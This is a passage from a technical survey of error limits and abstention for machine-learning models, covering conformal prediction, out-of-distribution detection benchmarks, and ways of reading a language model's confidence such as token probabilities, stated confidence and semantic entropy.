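where n is the number of examples and α the accepted share of misses. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set for a new input contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An input with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 gets a set of two classes, and one with 0.97 for a single class gets a set of one.

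The method works because the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the model is so poor that its scores are random noise, but the sets are then too large to be useful. With only eight calibration examples, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every class.

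Papers on the method call the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage". *Inclusion rate* is a clearer name, because "coverage" already means the share of inputs that a system answers.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. For a particular set of 99 examples, the true inclusion rate is typically between 87% and 93%, and there is about a 46% chance that it is below 90%. With 1,000 examples, it is usually between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibration sets of about that size.

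A 90% inclusion rate across all sets does not guarantee 90% accuracy if the system answers only when the set contains a single class and abstains otherwise. Suppose that 50 of 100 sets contain one class and eight of those are wrong, while two of the larger sets omit the right answer. The inclusion rate is 90%, but 16% of the answers the system gives are wrong.

### Conformal risk control

Some errors are partial. A program that outlines a growth in a medical image can miss a few of its pixels or all of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss with a known maximum B that can only fall as the output becomes more cautious. If λ is the degree of caution and R̂(λ) the average loss on n calibration examples, the method picks the smallest λ for which

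n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term treats the new case as if it had the worst possible loss. The average loss on new cases is then at most α.

One test of this method used images of polyps, which are growths in the gut. The loss is the share of true polyp pixels left unmarked, and a more cautious setting marks more pixels as possible polyp. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the formula allows an average loss of up to 9.91% on the calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits, the average loss on the remaining images was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average was therefore within the limit, but the loss exceeded 10% in many individual splits.

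The method requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. Selective risk doesn't meet this condition, because raising the threshold also removes right answers, as in the earlier example of ten ranked predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can then exceed its limit by almost any amount.

One general repair replaces each loss with its worst value at any stricter setting. This keeps the guarantee but makes the system abstain on everything. The usual formula for selective risk counts a right answer as 0, an abstention as α (the error limit) and a wrong answer as 1. A strict enough threshold would withhold every right answer, so after the repair each example counts at least α. The extra term for the new case then pushes the average above α at every threshold. A second repair smooths the average loss instead of each example's loss, but *Conformal Risk Control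 under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that this guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that it holds as the amount of data approaches infinity.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers a guarantee for selective classification that depends on how stable the threshold is. The system uses the lowest threshold that meets the limit α on the calibration set. Its error rate among answered inputs is then at most

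α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K]/(n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the ranking when someone removes one example. With 999 calibration examples, a limit of 5% and an average K of 5, the guaranteed rate is about 6%. A good ranking usually keeps K small. In practice, however, the team has to estimate K by resampling its data, so the allowance is itself only an estimate.

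A simpler option is to limit wrong answers as a share of all inputs, answered or not. This share is called the generalised risk. Raising the threshold never increases it, so ordinary conformal risk control applies. With 999 calibration examples and a limit of 1%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers on the calibration set.

### Guarantees for groups and individuals

The guarantees differ in what they limit and in how they treat the luck of the calibration draw.

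| Method | What stays within the limit | For which calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, corrected for the number of thresholds | Error rate among answered inputs | All but a share δ |
| Split conformal prediction | Share of sets that miss the right answer | On average |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss | On average |

All of them average over inputs. If sets contain the right answer for 98% of the people in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for only 18% of everyone else, the overall rate is

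0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%.

A patient in the smaller group gets a set that is usually wrong, from a system that meets its 90% target.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how close a method can get to a guarantee for each individual without assumptions about the data. In its example, a doctor predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 mmHg, and the patient wants such predictions to be right 95% of the time for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that any method with this guarantee must give intervals of infinite average width for almost every input, unless exactly the same input can recur.

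When inputs include continuous measurements such as weight, no two patients match exactly, so the data can't rule out that patients with one exact set of values respond completely differently from the rest. A guarantee without assumptions must hold even in that case, so the interval has to include every possible response.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% reliability within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals that are 99.5% reliable overall. Even if the 0.5% of predictions that fail all fell in one tenth of the population, only 5% of that group's predictions would be wrong. These intervals are usually much wider than 95% intervals, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

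The proof applies only when reliability is required for every conceivable subgroup. If the team names a few groups in advance, it can calibrate each one separately. In the example with rates of 98% and 18%, the smaller group would get its own cut-off and larger sets, and its inclusion rate would rise to at least 90%. This requires enough calibration examples from every group and a way to tell which group a new patient belongs to. For people who belong to several groups, Barber and colleagues use the widest interval that any of those groups requires. The intervals are useful only if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data.

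The correct class can also define the groups. A hospital may want sets that include the right answer for 95% of patients with cancer and for 95% of those without it. The hospital does not know a new patient's class, so it tests each possible class against that class's own cut-off, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe.

Within each group, the guarantee still holds only on average. Stronger claims about individual cases need assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès (2024) that gets closer to a guarantee for each case by assuming that the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

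### Exchangeability and shift

The conformal guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the new input are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Random draws from one unchanging population satisfy this. The assumption may fail when the calibration examples come from last year's patients and the new inputs from this year's, or when the calibration set includes only cases that were easy to label.

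The exact error bounds also assume that the cases are independent. Jürgens and colleagues' test set contains about six spectra per molecule. If the model misidentifies a molecule from one spectrum, it will probably misidentify it from others too, so 1,000 spectra may provide much less evidence than 1,000 unrelated cases.

The error rate can exceed the limit when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model is as accurate as before on each kind of input. Suppose 70% of the answered inputs are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and 30% are hard, with an error rate of 12%. The selective risk is 5%. If hard inputs come to make up 60% of the answered inputs, the selective risk rises to 8% at the same threshold.

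There is less evidence on how often limits fail in practice. When Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash fewer video frames, the error rate at a fixed threshold stayed about the same. Removing frames had equally little effect on the model's stated confidence and on confidence calculated from its output token probabilities. The study was too small to show that a limit would hold, although it didn't show one failing either. With all the frames, the system gave about 191 answers and got 18 wrong, so the exact 95% upper bound on its error rate was already about 14%.

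Rabanser's tests on damaged CIFAR-10 images are more worrying, because abstention fell much further short of the ideal there than on clean images. But these results are averages over all coverages, not error rates at a threshold chosen beforehand.

If only the mix of inputs changes, a team can give more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common. The team has to know or estimate how much more common they are, and errors in that estimate weaken the guarantee. If the relationship between inputs and correct answers also changes, the team needs newly labelled cases to set a new threshold.

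## Flagging inputs unlike the training data

An error limit that holds on the calibration set may fail on inputs unlike those in it. Developers can therefore add a second check, *out-of-distribution detection*, which tests whether an input resembles the training data. A confidence score is not enough to show this. For example, some models are trained on reference tumours to identify a tumour's type from chemical marks on its DNA. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns that such a model may still give a high-confidence prediction for a tumour whose type is missing from the reference data.

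### Why a classifier can be confident about an unknown class

A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart. Suppose a model separates cars from trucks by length alone, and the logarithm of its odds for "truck" is the length in metres minus 6. It gives a 4-metre object an 88% probability of being a car. It gives a 15-metre whale a 99.99% probability of being a truck, because 15 metres is far above the 6-metre boundary between the classes. Training did not correct this error because the examples were all cars or trucks, and the model cannot answer "neither" because its two probabilities must add up to 1.

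Networks with thousands of internal features have the same problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it photographs of dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector that used those features had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. (In this section, AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one.)

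### New classes and changed appearances

An input can be unfamiliar because it belongs to a new class (*semantic shift*) or because a known class looks different (*covariate shift*). For a dog classifier, a photograph of an aeroplane is a semantic shift and a pencil drawing of a dog is a covariate shift. The classifier should abstain on the aeroplane because any answer it gives will be wrong, but it may well classify the drawing correctly.

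Detectors built to flag images of new classes often also flag images of known classes that look different from the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers. In the standard test, a detector must separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from images of other classes. A second test adds drawings, damaged images and newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes, and counts flagging them as a mistake. On the harder group of new classes, the AUROC of plain softmax fell from 0.760 in the standard test to 0.608 in the second, and the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 0.10.

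Conversely, a detector that ignores style and image quality will let through a photograph so blurred that the classifier gets it wrong. A team therefore has to decide which kind of unfamiliar input it wants to catch before choosing a detector.

### What the main detectors compute

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest detector in 2017, which flags an input if the largest softmax probability is low. This detector would not flag the whale.

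The *energy score* uses the raw class scores z instead of the softmax probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

A higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Earlier, raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 gave the same softmax confidence as −3, −7 and −8, but their energies are −5.02 and 2.98, so this detector can tell them apart. It helps only if unfamiliar inputs produce low raw scores, and the whale does not produce them.

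Distance-based detectors apply the density principle, that a prediction is reliable only near training data, to the network's internal features. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's feature vector φ(x) is from the nearest class average μ_c:

d(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within classes, so a deviation counts more in a direction where they normally vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input two units from the average on the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, while an input two units away on the second has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16.

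*Nearest-neighbour* detectors instead use the distance from the input to the k-th closest training example. They don't assume each class forms a single cluster around its average, but they have to store the features of the training examples and search them for every input.

A *generative* model learns the probability density p(x) of the training data, and the detector flags inputs with low density. However, a more accurate density can make a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. The exact density of the familiar data is equal at −2 and 2, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. A detector using this density has an AUROC of about 0.86. One using a badly wrong model, centred far to the left so that larger values have lower density, has an AUROC of 0.92.

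The best score for flagging unfamiliar inputs would be the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), but its numerator is unknown. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to a real network's ImageNet features and found that detection improved when they made the model fit the familiar data less well.

*Outlier exposure* changes the training of the classifier. Developers add a collection of unfamiliar examples and minimise

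loss on familiar examples + α · loss on outliers,

where the second loss is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes. The weight α sets how much the outliers count.

### Benchmark standings

OpenOOD provides common test sets and code for comparing detectors. Its leaderboard went online in June 2023 with 40 methods, and this is the latest announcement listed in OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). Newer papers still use Zhang and colleagues' results for the main detectors as a baseline. The table gives the detectors' AUROC with ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet and with a smaller network on CIFAR-10. "Near" images are harder than "far" images to tell apart from images like the training data.

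| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.753 | 0.785 |
| Outlier exposure | – | – | 0.948 | 0.960 |

No detector is best on every dataset: ASH, which reshapes the network's internal activations before scoring, is the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Combining ASH with AugMix, a method that trains the classifier on altered copies of its images, gave the best result on images similar to ImageNet's, 0.822. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on ImageNet because it is hard to find training outliers that do not overlap with the test images.

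Newer detectors have raised some of these scores. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 on NINCO, one of the two near datasets for ImageNet, using a model trained on images and text. But at a threshold that classified 95% of one kind of image correctly, the detector misclassified 61% of the other kind.

Part of the reported progress may be an artefact of how researchers test detectors. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, studied detectors fitted on examples of unfamiliar data. Researchers usually test such a detector on other images from the same unfamiliar dataset, so it can do well by recognising that dataset without being any better at recognising unfamiliar images in general. Lee and Kang instead held out one whole dataset at a time for testing.

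Their starting point was a score that needs no unfamiliar data. It compares the distance to the nearest class with how much the distances to all the classes vary. Fitting a linear detector on the network's features had these effects:

| | No fitting | Fitted, same dataset | Fitted, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, fitting made the detector worse than no fitting. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as papers that use OpenOOD commonly do, did not inflate the gain in this way.

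Outlier exposure has a similar weakness. On CIFAR-100 it had the best AUROC (0.883) on near images, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training outliers that resembled one of the near test sets. Several methods that used no outliers did better on far images.

### When most flags are false alarms

The usefulness of a flag depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but AUROC does not. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of them and 5% of the familiar ones. It then flags 95 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct.

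| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, or about 16%. In general, if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, t is the share of those that the detector catches and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1% for half of the flags to be correct. If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, 68% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

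A false-alarm rate of 5% is also optimistic. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports higher rates for older detectors. When set to catch 95% of the far ImageNet images, softmax wrongly flags 51% of familiar images and energy wrongly flags 38%. If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, only about 2% of either detector's flags would be correct.

Such a detector can still be worth using if missing an unfamiliar input would be worse than doing the extra reviews. In the first example, reviewers check 590 inputs to find 95 unfamiliar ones, or about six reviews for each. Missing a rare tumour could easily be worse than doing six reviews. However, reviewers need to know that most flags will be false, or they may start to ignore them all.

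### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the errors a model makes on familiar ones. Suppose the 100 unfamiliar inputs above belong to new classes, so the classifier gets all of them wrong, and that it is 95% accurate on the 9,900 familiar inputs. It then makes 595 errors. If the false alarms are spread randomly across the familiar inputs, withholding the 590 flagged answers stops about 120 of these errors but also removes about 470 correct answers. The other 475 errors reach the user, nearly all of them on familiar inputs.

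If unfamiliar inputs belong to known classes but look different from the training examples, the model will still get some of them right, and flagging those only lowers coverage.

A detector's rank on a novelty benchmark is a poor guide to how well it will find errors. In OpenOOD's tests on a ResNet-50, nearest-neighbour distance was better than softmax at detecting images far from the training data. Heng and Soh used both methods to rank the same type of network's answers on ImageNet photographs, newly collected photographs, sketches and damaged images. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking of right above wrong answers and 1 is a random one, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.94 and plain softmax 0.23.

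### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is unsuited even to detecting novelty. Distance-based detectors test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, while detectors based on class scores test whether the model's choice of label is uncertain. Neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues look for cases where a detector's result differs from the correct answer to that question.

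A model can be unsure about a familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from several classes, so more than one label fits. Li and colleagues found that detectors based on class scores distinguished these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A model can also be confident about an unfamiliar input. On images of striped textures, all of these detectors performed about as well as chance. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models.

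To find out how much of the failure lies in the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on familiar and unfamiliar images, using labels that real detectors don't have. Even this classifier could not completely separate the harder unfamiliar datasets from the familiar images. Mahalanobis distance did worse, partly because it counts features that are irrelevant to the difference. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset hurt with others.

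They also consider several proposed remedies:

- *More data and larger models.* These help, but on one hard dataset, even with a very large network pretrained on images from the internet, the linear classifier's AUROC was still more than 0.05 short of a perfect 1. Li and colleagues attribute this shortfall to indistinguishable features and consider it unavoidable for any detector that uses them.
- *Epistemic uncertainty.* This shrinks as the amount of familiar training data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible.
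- *Outlier exposure.* It improved detection of most new classes, but accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%.
- *An extra "anything else" class.* Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

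An imperfect substitute can still be useful. An AUROC of 0.957 on far images is much better than chance, and a team that knows what kinds of odd input to expect can collect examples of them. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class works if its examples represent the inputs the system will receive, and they recommend pretraining on many classes. Their estimate of the unavoidable error may also be too high, because it comes from a linear classifier on one layer of the network. A more flexible detector, or one that uses other layers, might find differences that this one missed.

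The argument is also weaker against abstention than against novelty detection. If a photograph shows both a desk and a keyboard, it is reasonable for a system that can give only one label to abstain, even though the photograph resembles the training data. The model's doubt about the label is therefore relevant to selective prediction.

### Limits on learning to detect the unfamiliar

There is also a mathematical limit on what a detector can learn from familiar data. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs in use are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1. If they lie between 0.9 and 1, the best detector flags everything in that range, which catches all the unfamiliar inputs but also wrongly flags a tenth of the familiar ones. The familiar data are the same in both cases, so collecting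 more of them cannot determine which detector to use.

Fang and colleagues developed a theory of such limits in 2022. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), concludes that there may be no single algorithm that, given more and more data, approaches the best possible detector in every situation. It also identifies conditions under which learning is possible. In the example, knowing that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap would be enough.

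Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the earlier theory is too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough for every case considered, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the amount needed can depend on the case. Several negative results become positive when only non-uniform learnability is required, and they provide algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. These results are less reassuring for a team with a fixed dataset, which may not know whether its case needs more data than it has.

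### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

Heng and Soh avoid the question of novelty by scoring how likely an answer is to be wrong. They start from the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, a classical result in statistics. Applied to abstention, it implies that the best score is the ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w the density of those it gets wrong. Among all rules that withhold a given share of the right answers, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones.

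The densities are unknown, so Heng and Soh approximate them with distances. They run the classifier on its labelled training examples and divide these into the ones it gets right and the ones it gets wrong. The nearest-neighbour version of their score is

log(distance to wrong examples) − log(distance to right examples).

An input at a distance of 2 from the examples the classifier got right and 6 from those it got wrong scores log 3, or 1.10. An input at distances of 20 and 60 gets the same score, even though it is ten times as far from both. An input at distances of 20 and 10 scores −0.69, because it is closer to the classifier's mistakes. Heng and Soh make the same change to Mahalanobis distance, subtracting the distance to right examples from the distance to wrong ones.

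They also combine these scores with the *raw-score margin*, the difference between the two highest raw class scores. The table shows averages over the four kinds of image described above, on the same scale, where lower is better. EVA is a large image classifier.

| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.226 | 0.264 | 0.479 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.977 | 0.284 | 0.619 |
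| Nearest neighbours | 0.940 | 0.282 | 0.567 |
| Mahalanobis, wrong minus right | 0.380 | 0.180 | 0.263 |
| Nearest neighbours, wrong minus right | 0.521 | 0.188 | 0.235 |
| Raw-score margin | 0.207 | 0.172 | 0.239 |
| Margin + Mahalanobis, wrong minus right | 0.195 | 0.157 | 0.193 |
| Margin + nearest neighbours, wrong minus right | 0.202 | 0.166 | 0.187 |

Accounting for wrong examples improved the distance scores on every model, but on ResNet-50 both scores were still worse than plain softmax. Most of the improvement came from the margin, which requires no stored examples, and adding the new distance scores helped slightly more. On Amazon product reviews, the best combination barely beat softmax under distribution shift (0.387 against 0.401).

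The lemma guarantees the best ranking only if p_c and p_w describe the inputs the system meets in use. Heng and Soh estimate them from training data, so the guarantee does not cover shifted inputs, although the experiments suggest that the scores often still work on them. The method also needs examples of the network's mistakes, and a network that fits its training examples almost perfectly provides very few.

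### When familiar parts form an unfamiliar whole

An input can be new even if each of its parts is familiar. Biologists use models to predict how switching on two genes together changes a cell, often after measuring the effect of each gene alone. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) tested ways to find unreliable predictions for gene pairs the models had not seen.

Gao's own signal, *additive disagreement*, compares the prediction with the sum of the two measured single-gene effects. If one gene raises a given gene's activity by 2 units and the other raises it by 3, the sum is 5. A model that predicts 9 has added an interaction of 4 without having observed the pair. The signal averages the size of this difference over all the genes whose activity the model predicts.

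The main test used GEARS, a neural network for this task, and 75 predictions from three random splits of the data. The table shows how the average error changed after Gao withheld the half of the predictions that each signal rated riskiest.

| Signal | Change in average error |
|---|---|
| Additive disagreement | −38% |
| Size of the predicted effect | −38% |
| Disagreement among three trained models | −17% |
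| Nearest-neighbour distance | −16% |
| Mahalanobis distance | +7% |

Mahalanobis distance made the selection worse. It measures whether a pair's representation is unusual, and a pair of familiar genes can look ordinary even if nobody has measured their interaction. In two datasets, additive disagreement was also related to error in every other model Gao tested on unseen pairs, but the size of the predicted effect was almost unrelated to error for some models.

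The 38% makes the method look better than it is, because GEARS was a poor predictor. The simple sum of the two effects was more accurate than GEARS in all 75 cases. The sum's average error across all 75 was 0.0142, compared with 0.0207 for GEARS on the half that additive disagreement kept. A laboratory would do better to replace GEARS than to filter its predictions. The rank correlation between additive disagreement and error was 0.98 for GEARS but 0.53 for the most accurate model on these data, which was linear.

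The result also depends on how error is measured. When Gao measured it on only the 20 genes whose activity changed most, the signal's AUROC for finding bad GEARS predictions fell from 0.990 to 0.619. The signal is unavailable when one of the genes has never been measured alone. In a third dataset with such genes, withholding the 20% of predictions with the greatest nearest-neighbour distance reduced the error by about 12% for two of five models, but reduced it less or increased it for the other three.

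### Flagging unfamiliar cancer cases

A medical image may be unusual in only one part, and a detector must still decide whether to flag the patient's case. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* describes TRUECAM, a system that divides microscope slides of lung tissue into small tiles and scores each one. It uses the 20 lowest-scoring tiles to flag slides outside the model's scope, so that a large area of ordinary tissue does not hide a small strange one. TRUECAM also returns conformal prediction sets, whose guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. The study therefore tested how often the sets contained the right diagnosis as the proportion of out-of-scope slides grew, with and without the safeguards.

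*Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* describes a model that outlines structures on MRI scans of prostate cancer patients. The researchers used dropout sampling to measure how much the model's outputs disagreed. The average disagreement over a whole scan perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar scans, but this result comes from one set of unfamiliar scans and does not show that the detector would recognise subtler differences. The researchers suggest using the average to identify unfamiliar scans, then uncertainty at individual points to find likely errors in the outlines of familiar ones.

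## Reading a language model's confidence in its answer

Most of the confidence scores described so far start from a classifier's probability for each class. A language model instead assigns probabilities to *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

This product does not measure how likely the answer is to be right, partly because the same answer can be worded in many ways. For a question about the capital of France, a model might write "Paris" with a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.35 and "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.2. No single wording has a probability above 0.4, although all three mean the same thing and their combined probability is 0.95.

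Long answers also get lower probabilities than short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a 40-token answer about 0.015. Developers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which gives both answers the same score. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports some practical success with this correction but little theoretical justification for it.

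An answer may also contain several claims. A generated biography can give the right birthplace and the wrong profession, and one score for the whole text doesn't show which claim to doubt.

Even if a developer could add up the probabilities of every wording of an answer, the total would be the probability that the model gives that answer, not the probability that the answer is true. A model trained on text that repeats a common misconception may reproduce it nearly every time.

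### Token probabilities

Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the answer can be a single token, such as the option's number. The probabilities of the options then work like a classifier's softmax. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models without reasoning on two sets of such questions. The probability of the chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the confidence the models stated in words or numbers.

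Token probability is a weaker signal in reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. These steps usually settle the choice before the model reaches the answer token, so that token's probability is close to 1 even if a step was wrong. Kumaran found that stated confidence ranked the answers better than token probability did in four of seven combinations of reasoning model and dataset.

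The link between a model's answer probability and its correctness can even reverse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used Qwen3, an open model that can run with reasoning on or off. In the version with 8 billion parameters, a higher answer probability could indicate a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. A team that set its confidence threshold in one mode and then switched to the other could therefore withhold right answers and show wrong ones.

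For free text, developers can turn the check into a question the model answers with a single token. In the *P(True)* method, they show the model its own answer, along with alternatives it generated, and ask whether its own answer is true or false. The confidence score is the probability of the token for "true".

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 100 or a label such as "fairly confident". This works with any model that returns text. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes variants in which the model reasons before it gives a number, or lists several candidate answers with a probability for each. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that asking for reasoning and confidence together can lower the accuracy of the model's answers in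 mathematics.

Small changes to the request can also produce unrelated scores. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats:

- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

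The rank correlation was 0.13 between the models' confidence numbers and their labels, 0.25 between the labels and their choices to answer or pass, and −0.07 between the numbers and the choices. With a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, answering is the better choice whenever the probability of being right is above 2/3. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases but passed on about 27% of these, so the number and the choice can't both reflect the same estimate of being right.

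A developer who can see token probabilities can get a finer score from the same request. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes prompting the model to write its confidence as a decimal, then averaging over all ten possible first digits after the decimal point. Each digit counts as the middle of its range and is weighted by its probability. If the digit 9 has a probability of 0.6 and the digit 5 has a probability of 0.4, the model will usually state 0.9, but the average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79.

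### Agreement and semantic entropy

Developers can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. A program can count identical numbers or option letters, but free text requires a way to recognise different wordings of the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues' *semantic entropy* does this in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. The main experiments used ten.
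2. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group. If each implies the other in the context of the question, add the answer to that group. Otherwise start a new group. A language model judges whether one answer implies another.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the answers.
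4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with six, three and one answers. Using the shares, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning would have a semantic entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would have 2.30 nats. If all ten were worded differently, entropy calculated from the wordings would be 2.30 whatever the answers meant. Semantic entropy also depends on how the answers outside the largest group are divided. If the four minority answers all had different meanings, the largest group would still hold 60% of the answers, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

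Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from 2023 and five sets of questions. It had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The classifier did worse on questions from a dataset it wasn't trained on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

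Mistakes in the grouping lead to wrong scores. In one example, the method separated "1 October 1998" from "1998", so a correct answer looked uncertain. The research group's blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (OATML, 2024), describes the opposite mistake, in which the system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

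Long answers need an extra step. If a model writes a biography twice, it may cover the person's family the first time and their career the second, but this difference doesn't show whether either account is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The score for a claim was the semantic entropy of these answers and the claim itself, averaged over its questions. This score detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

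OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer, because the system has to generate and compare several answers.

### Probes of internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's internal activations. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses probes to estimate semantic entropy without sampling multiple answers. This takes much less computation than sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals.

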